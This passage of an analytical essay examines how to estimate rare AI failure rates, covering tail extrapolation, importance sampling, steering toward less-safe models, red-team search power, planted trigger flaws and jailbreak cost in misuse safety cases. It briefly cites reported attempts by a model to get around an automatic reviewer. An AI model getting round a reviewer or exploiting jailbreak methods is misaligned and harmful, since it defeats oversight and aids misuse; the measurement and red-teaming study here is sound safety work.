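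Recent work looks for a position between these two. Salako and Muhammad cite extensions of conservative Bayesian inference that let an assessor reuse evidence from before a change, if the assessor has grounds to believe the system has improved. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a car that drives in the same city in a new season. The assessor may have good reasons to think the new conditions are no more dangerous than the old, but existing safety frameworks don't specify how much weight to give this belief.

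Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that the old version of a model fails less than once in a million queries, and 90% sure that the new version is no worse. The chance that at least one of these beliefs is wrong is at most 5% + 10% = 15%, so the assessor can be at least 85% sure that the new version meets the target before testing it. More evidence about the old version could raise this lower limit to at most 90%. Raising it further would require testing the new version or finding better reasons to think it is no worse.

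For short answers, a developer can avoid relying on old evidence by repeating the whole test for each release, which costs $12,000 at the prices above. For agents, repeating the test would cost $16.5 million per release, so it matters more whether old evidence still applies. The alternative is a gradual release. Salako and Muhammad describe a scheme for cars in which each stage of deployment depends on a conservative prediction of failure-free operation over the next period, so that few people are exposed while the record is short. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an agent that has completed a million tasks without a failure has a 95% chance of completing about 53,000 more without one. A developer who wanted that much assurance at every stage, and had no other evidence, could increase the agent's total exposure by only about 5% each time.

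## The case that rare failure rates can be estimated from affordable tests

The test sizes calculated so far apply when the tester only marks each answer as a pass or a failure. A thousand passes then give the same bound on the failure rate whether the model came close to failing fifty times or never. Several research groups have proposed methods that use more information than the pass or fail mark, or that test where failures are common and then correct the result. Some groups report estimates for failures as rare as one in 100,000 from about a thousand graded answers.

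Developers still mostly estimate failure rates by counting failures in test samples. Reichherzer and colleagues cite OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports attempts to get around an automatic reviewer in 0.0% of samples.

The research on language models goes back to *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), in which Wu and Hilton defined the problem of *low probability estimation*. This means finding the probability that a model's output has a given property when its inputs come from a given distribution, even if that probability is too small to measure by counting. They studied the simple case of how often a model that always picks its most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) will pick one particular token.

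### Rare inputs and rare answers

A failure rate of one in a million can mean that one query in a million fails every time, or that every query fails once in a million samples. Most models probably have some of both, and a method that measures one kind of failure can miss the other completely.

Wu and Hilton's models always give the same answer to the same input, so a failure is rare only if the inputs that cause it are rare. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Angell and colleagues, instead estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed query. They put 313 plainly harmful requests to five small models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%.

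The failure rate for one query is a poor guide to the rate for another, even if the two mean the same thing. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each query 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one query about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%.

### Extrapolating from the highest scores

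Jones and colleagues estimate the risk from rare inputs by measuring each test query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a sampled response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They use the highest values to forecast the highest probabilities among many more queries. A query that produces the behaviour once in 10,000 samples will pass an ordinary test, but it is closer to failing than one that does so once in a billion.

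They convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p. It is about −2.6 when p is one in a million, −1.5 when p is 1%, and 0.4 when p is 50%. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, extreme value theory (the statistics of maxima) suggests that for many distributions the highest scores lie close to a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to rarer queries.

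Suppose a test has 1,000 queries. The tenth highest elicitation probability is 10^-6 and the highest is 10^-4. To keep the arithmetic simple, draw the line through these two points instead of fitting it to all ten. The score rises by 0.41 when queries become ten times rarer, which is the same as multiplying the exponent of p by two-thirds. The exponent goes from −6 to −4, then to −2.67, −1.78 and so on:

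| One query in | Score | Elicitation probability at least | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 0.000001 | Measured |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.0001 | Measured |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.0022 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 0.017 | Forecast |
| 1 million | −1.00 | 0.065 | Forecast |
| 1 billion | 0.21 | 0.45 | Forecast |

No query in the test failed more than once in 10,000 samples, but the worst of a million queries is forecast to fail 6.5% of the time. The line also gives the overall failure rate, which is the average elicitation probability, as about 1.3 in a million. Estimating such a rate to within 10% by counting failures would take about 75 million trials. Roughly nine-tenths of the forecast failures come from queries rarer than one in 1,000, so the result depends almost entirely on the part of the line that nobody has measured.

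The forecast is also sensitive to the measurements. For a million queries, it would have been 1.3% if the highest probability in the test had been about three times lower, and 20% if that probability had been about three times higher. Fitting ten points reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all seeking instructions for making that substance. They made forecasts from 100, 500 or 1,000 of these queries and compared the forecasts with the results from separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and the corresponding base models. To avoid sampling millions of answers, they usually calculated the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions directly from the tested model's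 token probabilities.

The comparison method, a log-normal forecast, fits a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary queries determine the shape of the tail.

| Quantity forecast | Average error, line through the top ten | Average error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold, from 1,000 queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

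Errors are measured in powers of ten, so an error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50. Forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If the 1.7 and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The forecast was too low, and so falsely reassuring, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

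Errors were much smaller in a more realistic test. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 complete answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each for a keyword that useful instructions would contain. The average error was 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of 1.5. This test excluded substances for which one of the first 100 queries worked at least half the time. The probabilities were also larger than in the main experiment, and a true value near one leaves less room for error measured in powers of ten.

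These forecasts all assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, which may not hold in deployment and won't hold for attackers who adapt. The forecasts also covered at most a thousand times as many queries as the test. Jones and colleagues think that forecasts for billions of queries need only slightly more extrapolation. The distance is short on a logarithmic plot, but a billion queries can include kinds of query that a thousand do not.

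### Why forecasts run high or low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) analyse this method's errors in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* and find that it tends to forecast too high because of the fitting procedure, not the model.

The procedure treats the highest of 1,000 scores as roughly the score of a one-in-1,000 query. But the highest score in a random sample varies, and its average rarity on a logarithmic scale is about one in 1,780. The tenth highest averages one in 105, close to the one in 100 that the procedure assumes. The difference between the two scores therefore reflects, on average, about a seventeenfold increase in rarity, but the procedure attributes it to a tenfold increase, so its forecast scores rise too fast as queries get rarer.

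*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, apparently an earlier version of the same work, calls this the safety-favourable direction. Schwarzer and Niekum now warn against treating it as a safety margin, because its size depends on the number of points in the fit, the length of the extrapolation and the shape of the tail. If the true tail bends away from a straight line, the forecast can be too high or too low.

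If a kind of prompt that causes failures is too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear in use, the line is fitted only to the other prompts, and the forecast failure rate is too low.

Schwarzer and Niekum found that the forecast was too low in practice as well. They used real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, they extrapolated only about eightfold, from 250 prompts to another 2,050, and the forecast for the worst of the new prompts was about 60 times too low.

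Their remedy is to fine-tune the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. But a model can also become more predictable by becoming worse. When they trained without a safeguard against this and always divided the prompts the same way, the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The training also needs large sets of prompts that already include the rare kind, so it can't protect against a kind the developer has never seen.

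### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* avoids the fitted line. The tester deliberately chooses inputs that are likely to fail, and then gives each failure less weight to compensate. If P(z) is the probability of input z in real use and Q(z) is its probability in the test, the estimate from n trials is

(1/n) × Σ f(zᵢ) P(zᵢ)/Q(zᵢ)

where f is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an assistant calculates medicine doses. One query in 1,000 gives the patient's weight in pounds, and the assistant gets 2% of those wrong, so the failure rate from this cause is 2 × 10^-5. A tester runs 10,000 trials, half of them with weights in pounds, and finds about 100 failures. Because the test overrepresents pounds, the tester multiplies each failure by 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. The estimate is then 100 × 0.002/10,000 = 2 × 10^-5, with a standard error of about 10%. With randomly sampled queries, the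 tester would have needed about 5 million trials to find 100 failures.

The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions, provided that every input that can fail has some chance of appearing in the test. If that chance is small, however, a single test can still be far off. Suppose that one query in 100,000 gives the weight in stones, and that the assistant always gets these wrong. The true failure rate is then 3 × 10^-5. The 5,000 trials without pounds have only a 5% chance of including a query in stones. In the other 95% of tests, the tester reports 2 × 10^-5, a third too low, with the same small standard error. When a query in stones does appear, the failure is weighted by about 2, and the estimate jumps to 2.2 × 10^-4, seven times too high. Over many tests, these estimates still average to the true rate.

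### Finding the inputs that fail

In the example, the tester already knew that pounds were a problem, but with the *cross-entropy method* the tester can learn this from the test. Kim, Gu and colleagues applied the method to school arithmetic problems in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026). They took nine problems from a standard benchmark and changed the names and numbers to make about 100,000 versions of each. Three small models answered each question several times, and the most common answer counted.

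The method first samples names and numbers uniformly at random. Each round makes the names and numbers from failed versions somewhat more likely in the next, with weights that correct for how often it was already sampling them. After ten rounds, it mixes the learned distribution with the uniform one so that every version keeps some chance of appearing. It then uses importance sampling to estimate the failure rate.

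This works because the failures were concentrated on particular values in the problems. In a problem about juggling, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when two-sevenths of the golf balls were blue. In another problem, 86% of the failures of a Qwen model occurred when the recipe had one cup of water, which the model converted into teaspoons without being asked.

The largest saving was a factor of 156, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem with a vote among 16 answers. On the same problem, a vote among four answers gave hardly any saving. Every other pair of model and problem had a saving below a factor of 18, and many stayed below five. Voting helps the method because it removes occasional errors and leaves the mistakes that a model makes every time. These savings may not carry over to an ordinary chatbot, because it gives only one answer.

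The precise estimates were for failure rates of about 0.01% to 0.1%, or three to four nines, rather than the five nines in the title. When a model made no mistakes in a million trials, Kim and colleagues reported a conventional upper bound of about five in a million. The learning procedure can't improve on that bound in such a case, because it leaves the distribution unchanged until a failure occurs. If a model failed one question in 10 million, even ten rounds of 100,000 questions, the most they used, would usually produce no failures to learn from.

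If answers can be graded by how bad they are, a test can also approach rare failures in stages. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) start with random prompts, keep those with the worst results, generate variations that are at least as bad, and repeat. If each of four stages keeps the worst tenth, the remaining prompts represent the worst one in 10,000 of the original distribution. They used this method to find prompts that make models produce extremely long answers, with as few as 200 evaluations and without access to the models' internals. But the original distribution consists of artificial strings of tokens, and they say that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment.

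### Sampling from a less safe model

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate the probability of rare harmful answers to a fixed query. This requires a second model that often gives harmful answers but otherwise resembles the target. They make one by *activation steering*. They compare the target model's average internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then add the difference to its activity as it generates text.

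A language model assigns a probability to every token it writes, so the probability of a complete answer is the product of its token probabilities. If the steered model writes a harmful answer with probability 10^-2 and the target would write it with probability 10^-6, that answer gets a weight of 10^-4. Adding up the weights of the harmful answers sampled from the steered model and dividing by the total number of samples estimates the target's harmful-answer rate.

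Very strong steering produces many harmful answers, but the target might almost never write them. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the two models' probabilities, or switch back to the target after the first few tokens. They choose the best combination by using a version of the cross-entropy method on a tenth of the queries. The estimates agreed with direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000.

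The direct check used 10,000 samples per query, so it provides very little evidence about rates much below one in 10,000. The comparison also excluded queries whose samples contained no harmful answer, although the method produces estimates for such queries too, including one of 5 × 10^-12 for Phi-4. Supporting even an upper bound at that level by counting would take about 600 billion answers. Angell and colleagues did confirm that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner under ordinary sampling.

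### Extrapolating between two models

Two other methods also measure a failure in a less safe model, but then track its rate through a series of intermediate models to the target model. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri used Qwen3-4B and a version of it whose tendency to refuse had been removed. They blended the scores that the two models give each possible next token, where α = 0 gives the altered model and α = 1 the original. They found that once the compliance rate drops below about 50%, its logarithm falls roughly linearly as α increases.

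Suppose, for illustration, that the blend complies with a harmful request 20% of the time at α = 0.5 and 4% of the time at α = 0.6. Each step of 0.1 divides the rate by five, so the original model (α = 1) should comply with probability 6.4 × 10^-5. If the second measurement had been 5%, the estimate would have been about 2 × 10^-4, three times higher.

The reported saving of up to thirtyfold was measured on a task other than estimating a rate. Pernice and Aranguri took requests that the original model refused 100 times out of 100, and tested whether the method could distinguish those the model would accept at least once in 100,000 attempts from the rest. They scored the method by the chance that it ranks a request of the first kind above one of the second, so a method that made every rate ten times too high would get the same score. They also found that extrapolation beat importance sampling,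 but they drew the samples for that comparison from the fully altered model, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues use.

Reichherzer and colleagues call their method Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE). It needs two versions of a model, one from before and one from after fine-tuning meant to suppress the failure. They reverse the change that fine-tuning made to the token probabilities and keep going in that direction, past the original model, until failures are common. In their example with secret tokens, this produced 124 failures in 1,024 samples.

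Pernice and Aranguri need measurements at several points to fit a line. ALE gets both the rate and the slope from one. For each failing answer, Reichherzer and colleagues calculate how fast its log-probability changes along the path, and the average over the failing answers equals the slope of the log failure rate at that point. If P* is the failure rate measured at position α* and s is the slope, the estimate at position β is

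P(β) = P* × e^((β − α*)s)

They choose the position from samples that nobody has to grade, by measuring how far the amplified model's answers have drifted from the original's.

Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of a direct count. The same samples can also be used for importance sampling, so the study compares the two approaches fairly well. Importance sampling did slightly better on short expressions, where a failure can take only one form, but it sometimes failed badly on longer pieces of code. In one case, the amplified model never wrote any of the faulty programs that the target wrote, so importance sampling gave an estimate of 1.3% of the true rate, with a 95% interval that ran only from 0.8% to 2% of the true rate.

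Extrapolation gave 1.31 times the true rate in that case, but in others its estimates were as low as one-eighth of the true rate and as high as five times it. It avoids the largest errors by assuming that the log failure rate continues in a straight line, which the samples can't confirm.

### How far the checks reach

| Method | What is rare | Needs a fitted trend | Direct check |
|---|---|---|---|
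| Jones and colleagues | The query | Yes | Up to 90,000 queries for the highest probability |
| Kim and colleagues | The question, after a vote | No | All 100,000 or so versions of each problem |
| Angell and colleagues | The answer | No | 10,000 answers per query |
| Pernice and Aranguri | The answer | Yes | 100,000 answers per request, for ranking only |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | The answer | Yes, with importance sampling as a cross-check | Direct counts with at least five failures, down to a few in 100,000 |

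These checks show that the methods can work for failure rates of roughly one in 1,000 to one in 100,000. They don't directly support estimates at the target for emergency advice, one in 30 million, which is at least 300 times lower. The models were also small or, in Claude's case, from 2024, and none of these studies included long agent tasks. Savings would matter most for agents, because counting their failures is so expensive.

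Steering and both path methods require a model's token probabilities and a related but less safe model. Developers have both, but outside evaluators of a closed model usually do not.

A more basic limit is that none of the methods can rule out a kind of failure that never appeared in the test. In the worked example of tail extrapolation, 1,000 queries led to an estimated failure rate of 1.3 in a million. By the zero-failure bound, those queries can't rule out another kind of query that always fails and makes up 0.3% of use, which would raise the failure rate more than 2,000-fold. Accepting the lower figure means assuming that the unseen queries resemble the tested ones. Importance sampling has the same limit. If half of 10,000 trials are ordinary queries, only those 5,000 protect against an unknown kind of failure, and they support a bound of about six in 10,000.

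These methods are better at rejecting a system than at approving one, because any kind of failure that the tester missed can only add to the true rate. If a sound importance-sampling estimate based on many failures is ten times the target, the developer has good reason to hold the system back. An estimate that is a tenth of the target shows only that the known kinds of failure are rare enough, though it is still useful for comparing two versions of a model or checking whether a fix worked.

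### What validation would settle the matter

For short answers, a developer could test the methods at the rates that matter. Measuring a failure rate of one in a million to within 10% takes 100 million trials, which would cost $400,000 at the $0.004 per answer assumed earlier.

The forecasters would work from a few thousand queries and publish their estimates and intervals before the count began. The large test would use later queries from real traffic and include failures that the small test never produced. Without telling the forecasters, other people would also plant some flaws, such as a wrong answer triggered by a phrase that appears in one query out of 100,000. If the methods are sound, about 95% of the 95% intervals should contain the direct count. The estimates for the planted flaws would show how inaccurate the methods are when their assumptions are wrong.

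Showing that tenfold underestimates happen less than 5% of the time would take 60 independent forecasts without one, by the zero-failure bound. In the best record so far, from Reichherzer and colleagues, four of 41 estimates were off by more than a factor of three. Even if those estimates were independent, the upper bound on the share of misses would be about 21%. The real uncertainty is larger because the estimates all come from variants of one model and several share the same task.

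## The case that frequency is the wrong measure under adversarial search

The methods described so far estimate how often a system fails when its inputs follow the operational profile. An attacker instead searches for an input that makes the system fail and then uses it as often as they like. Some people therefore argue that what matters under adversarial search is whether such an input exists and how hard it is to find.

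In cryptography, a random guess at a 128-bit key succeeds with a probability of about 3 × 10^-39, far below any target in aviation, but a person who has the key gets in every time. Anderson points out in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* that cryptographers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the opponent knows the design and lacks only the key. A system can be secure under that assumption because its designer knows what the secret is, can make it long enough and can replace it. An AI developer who relies on failure-causing prompts being rare doesn't know what those prompts are, how many there are, or who has already found one.

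Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions only when a request contains a certain odd phrase, and the phrase turns up by chance in one query in 10^12. At a billion queries a day, that is about one failure every 2.7 years. If somebody posts the phrase on a forum, the model fails for everyone who copies it, even though the model hasn't changed. The FAA avoids this problem by excluding sabotage from its numerical analysis, but a developer worried about misuse can't exclude deliberate attacks.

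### Two systems with the same failure rate

Two systems can both fail on one query in a thousand and still be very different to attack. In system A, every prompt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing each time someone sends it. In system B, one prompt in a thousand always fails and the others never do.

| What the attacker does | Chance of a failure, system A | Chance of a failure, system B |
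|---|---|---|
| Sends one random prompt once | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Sends the same random prompt 1,000 times | 63% | 0.1% |
| Sends 1,000 different random prompts once each | 63% | 63% |
| Sends the worst prompt once, knowing which it is | 0.1% | 100% |

The 63% is 1 − 0.999^1000. An attacker on system A can only keep trying, because there is no special prompt to find. On system B, repeating a random prompt hardly helps, but a failing prompt works every time once the attacker finds it. An attacker who needs fifty harmful answers has to send about 50,000 queries to system A. On system B, fifty queries are enough once the attacker knows a failing prompt that works for each of the requests. If the developer closes any account after a hundred refusals, an attacker on system A has about a 10% chance of getting at least one harmful answer per account, while an attacker with the right prompt for system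 B never triggers the rule.

An ordinary test that samples each prompt once can't distinguish the systems, since both produce about three failures in 3,000 queries. Resending the failed prompts would distinguish them almost immediately. Jones and colleagues forecast both the chance of at least one failure, which is the same for the two systems, and the highest elicitation probability, which is 0.1% for system A but rises to 100% for system B once the sample contains a failing prompt.

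### What an unsuccessful search means

Suppose a red team makes 10,000 attempts on a model and none succeeds. This result doesn't justify using the zero-failure bound to report that the model's failure rate is below three in 10,000. The red team chose each attempt based on earlier ones, so the attempts did not come from a fixed distribution and may be variations on thirty ideas. Even if the bound were valid, it would apply only to the red team's own mix of attempts, which an attacker has no reason to copy.

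Random search comes closer to a series of independent trials. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested each of four models on 1,000 random combinations of known techniques, out of more than 100 million possible ones. They counted a combination as a *universal jailbreak* if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one field, such as chemistry or cybersecurity. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If the 1,000 were a simple random sample, the zero-failure bound on the share of combinations that are universal jailbreaks is 0.3%, which would still allow 300,000 of them. The share also depends heavily on how the combinations are chosen. On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of 500 that experts put together.

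A failed search is still evidence, and Bayes' theorem gives its weight. Let π be the probability, before the search, that the system has a flaw of the kind the team is looking for. Let w be the *power* of the search, the probability that it would find such a flaw if there were one. After a search that finds nothing, the probability of a flaw is

π(1 − w) / (π(1 − w) + 1 − π)

With π at 90% and w at 50%, this is 0.45/0.55, or about 82%.

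| Power of the search | Chance of a flaw afterwards, if 90% before | Chance of a flaw afterwards, if 99% before |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 98% |
| 90% | 47% | 91% |
| 99% | 8% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 0.9% | 9% |

The last column may be more realistic for language models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Anthropic seems to have reasoned similarly about Fable 5. Testers spent thousands of hours on the model's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says someone will probably find one eventually.

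More searching helps only if it brings new ideas. Suppose there is a 90% probability that a system has a flaw, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it exists. Five failed searches would reduce that probability to 22% if their chances of success were independent, and would reduce it less if the searchers had all read the same papers. A failed search is also stronger evidence against many flaws than against one. A team with a 5% chance of finding any particular flaw would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of sixty, so its failure makes it unlikely that there are sixty flaws but barely changes the probability that there is exactly one.

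Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, explains why even a huge defensive effort can miss what an attacker finds. He imagines a large program with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to appear. Paddy, the attacker, tests for 1,000 hours a year and finds about one bug. Brian, the defender, tests for 10 million hours a year, 10,000 times as much as Paddy. He finds about 10,000 bugs, but the chance that Paddy's is among them is only 1%. (Anderson's own figures are 100,000 bugs and 10%, which would take 100 million hours.) The result depends on the program having many bugs. With only ten, Paddy would need about 100,000 years to find his first.

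### Planted flaws, exhaustive tests and proof

A developer can measure a red team's power by planting flaws, even though the team can't calculate it. Someone outside the team trains the model to misbehave in response to, say, twenty triggers, and the team searches without knowing what they are. If the team finds twelve, its estimated power against such flaws is 60%, with a 95% interval from about 36% to 81%.

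If the team finds all twenty planted flaws, its power to detect a flaw is at least 86% at 95% confidence. With a 90% prior that the system has a real flaw, a search that finds none would still leave a probability of up to 56% that one exists. Reducing that to 5% would require a power of 99.4%, and demonstrating this would take about 510 planted flaws with none missed. The planted flaws also have to be as hard to find as real ones. The people who plant them can use only kinds of flaw they have thought of, but the worrying flaws are the ones nobody on either side has thought of.

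Only an exhaustive search, or a proof that covers every input, can establish that no flaw exists. Ashmore could test all 134 million inputs of a small program in a few hours. But there are 10^500 possible hundred-token prompts from a vocabulary of 100,000, and testing each one once would not be enough because the model samples its answers. A proof requires an exact definition of failure, and nobody has one for "dangerous advice".

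Anderson proposes making the security-critical part of a system small enough for testers to find all its bugs. For an AI system, this means proving properties of the software around the model. If that software gives an assistant no access to customer records, no prompt can make the assistant reveal them, so the developer has to check the access controls but doesn't have to test prompts. This doesn't help when the harmful output is text that the model itself can write.

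### Effort to first success

If a developer can't establish that a system has no flaws, they can instead measure how much work it takes to find the first one, in hours, money or queries. A failed search still gives a lower bound on that effort, which is the amount the team put in.

Systems that all have jailbreaks can still differ in how much effort it takes to find one. AISI found that the expert time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose fortyfold between two models released six months apart, although both had one. Timm and colleagues put the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the two models that withstood every attack, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives a lower limit of about $14,000. This limit applies to random search and assumes that a universal jailbreak exists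 among the combinations searched, so it provides little information about the cost of methods outside those combinations.

Effort is hard to record accurately. Participants in the red-team programme of *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reported their own development time, and people may forget false starts or leave out what they learned on an earlier model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) cautions that its red-teamers were paid once they got half the detail an unprotected model would give, so they had little reason to look for a stronger attack. The participants were also only a subset of possible attackers.

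The first success comes sooner when many people search. Suppose one expert takes 1,000 hours on average and is equally likely to succeed in any hour. If 1,000 such experts search independently, the first success takes about one hour on average. The total effort is the same, but a popular model may attract that many people in its first weekend. If the finder publishes the method, everyone else needs only the time it takes to copy and paste it.

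Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks has four components. They are how much the attacker gains, how many tasks the technique works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and *discoverability*. Discoverability is zero for a technique that takes months of specialist work and highest for one that is already public, so a jailbreak's severity can increase when someone posts it.

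### From effort to risk

A safeguard that takes 200 hours to break is likely to stop attackers who give up after ten hours, but not those willing to spend a year. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could use such numbers to estimate harm. Its example is a hypothetical assistant that could help novices with budgets under $30,000 cause large-scale harm.

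Experts first write a set of requests that represent the path to that harm. Members of a red team then try to get useful answers to them, in any order, and the developer records how many answers each member has obtained after each hour of work. The red team may buy or look up jailbreaks, as attackers could. When suspicious requests would have led to a ban, the developer lets the member continue and adds the time they would have lost. The result is E(r), the time it takes to evade the safeguards for r requests.

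An attacker with unrestricted access who makes Q requests a day needs r/Q days for r requests. With safeguards, the same progress takes r/Q + E(r) days. If p_pre(t) and p_post(t) are the chances of success after t days without and with safeguards, then

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Let a be the number of attempts a year, D the expected damage from a success, T the time an attacker is willing to spend, and p_none the chance of success without the assistant. The annual damage the assistant adds is

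a × D × (average of p_post(T) − average of p_none(T))

where the averages run over attackers with different amounts of patience. The table uses invented numbers. In the last two columns, safeguards make all progress take two or four times as long.

| Time the attacker will spend | Share of attackers | No assistant | Unprotected assistant | Twice as long | Four times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
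| 3 months | 50% | 0% | 1% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 6 months | 40% | 0.1% | 4% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 12 months | 10% | 1% | 10% | 4% | 1% |
| Average chance of success | | 0.14% | 3.1% | 0.9% | 0.18% |

With ten attempts a year, the unprotected assistant adds about 0.3 successes a year. Safeguards that double the time reduce this to 0.076, and safeguards that quadruple the time reduce it to 0.004, or one success in 250 years. Every attacker in the last column can still get past the safeguards, but most give up first.

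The estimate holds only until someone releases a universal jailbreak, when E(r) drops towards zero and the risk climbs towards that of the unprotected assistant. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the red team continue after deployment, and the developer commits to fixing the safeguards or restricting access within a month. In their simulation, the risk crosses the threshold three months after the jailbreak's release, because attackers still need time to carry out their plans. They acknowledge that the argument is hard to make for harms that take only a few requests or a few days.

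They call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They say some of its assumptions are false, but that a developer can make all of them cautious. The simulation's assumption that a published jailbreak does not change the number of attempts seems especially doubtful, because easy access may well tempt people who would not otherwise have tried.

### Replies

The safety case already contains the main reply to the view that frequency doesn't matter. Its variable *a* is a frequency, the number of attempts a year, and the average over *T* reflects how persistent attackers are. The existence of a failure would settle the question only if attackers had unlimited time and skill. Anthropic expects people who want a model's help with weapons to need dozens of queries over weeks or months, so one failure would not get them far.

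*Why Security is Hard*, a set of lecture slides, gives the traditional maxim that the defender must eliminate every exploitable vulnerability while the attacker needs only one. Gaynor, in *The worst truism in information security*, objects that this makes anything short of perfection look worthless. He also warns that defenders may badly miscalculate the attacker's budget, so they should be conservative. In the invented example, with safeguards that double the time, the most patient tenth of attackers account for 44% of the successes, so an estimate based on the typical attacker would miss nearly half the danger.

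In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* traces the order to a possible jailbreak that Amazon researchers had reported. Anthropic believed this one narrow bypass was the reason, and replied that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. Its own aim was to make universal jailbreaks "very expensive to produce" and to detect their use quickly. The company has an obvious interest in that answer, but AISI's record supports its premise that no model would currently meet a standard of no jailbreaks at all.

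*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The protection this gives depends on whether the remaining cases behave like system A or system B. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting through, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success, but they also give monitoring 300 opportunities to detect the attack. If certain wordings always get through, an attacker needs to find only one of them.

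The number of attempts on a model also depends on its competitors. Timm and colleagues found that the cost of a jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold, and point out that people stopped by one model can look for another. Expensive safeguards on one model may therefore reduce its developer's share of the harm without much reducing the total.

Failure rates are still needed for accidents. Any assistant will surely give bad advice in response to some wording of a question about chest pain, so knowing that such a wording exists doesn't help a developer decide whether to release the assistant. The people at risk aren't searching for that wording, so how many of them get the bad advice depends on how often the wording comes up in ordinary use. For them, systems A and B are equally dangerous.

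## What counts as one trial

Every failure rate has a unit of exposure. For an AI system, that unit can be a token, query, conversation, task, hour, user or campaign (a series of attempts at the same goal). The same system can meet a target in one unit and miss it by a factor of a hundred in another.

### From steps to users

Suppose a coding agent works in steps. In each step, the model writes an answer of 200 tokens and takes one action, such as editing a file. One step in 100,000 contains an error that the agent does not correct, and any such error ruins the task. A task takes 1,000 steps and four hours, a conversation covers two tasks, and a user assigns 100 tasks a year. If p is the failure rate per step and steps fail independently, the chance of at least one failure in m steps is

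P = 1 − (1 − p)^m

| Unit | Steps | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Token | 1/200 | 5 × 10^-8 |
| Step (one query to the model) | 1 | 10^-5 |
| Hour | 250 | 0.25% |
| Task | 1,000 | 1% |
| Conversation | 2,000 | 2% |
| User, over a year | 100,000 | 63% |

If the developer promises fewer than one failure in 10,000, the agent's failure rate is 1/2,000 of that limit per token and a tenth of it per step, but 100 times the limit per task. Per hour, it fails about 250 times as often as the loosest industrial band for continuously running safety functions allows. With 10,000 users, about 10,000 tasks fail each year, whichever unit the developer uses. Large units also lose information, since a user with one ruined task and a user with ten each count as one failure in the last row.

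The formula also works backwards. For a 1,000-step task to succeed 99% of the time, the failure rate per step has to be

1 − 0.99^(1/1000) ≈ 10^-5

An agent with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 steps completes 90% of 1,000-step tasks, and one with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 completes only 37%. These figures assume that the agent never fixes its errors. If it notices and fixes nine errors in ten, an agent with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 completes 99% of these tasks.

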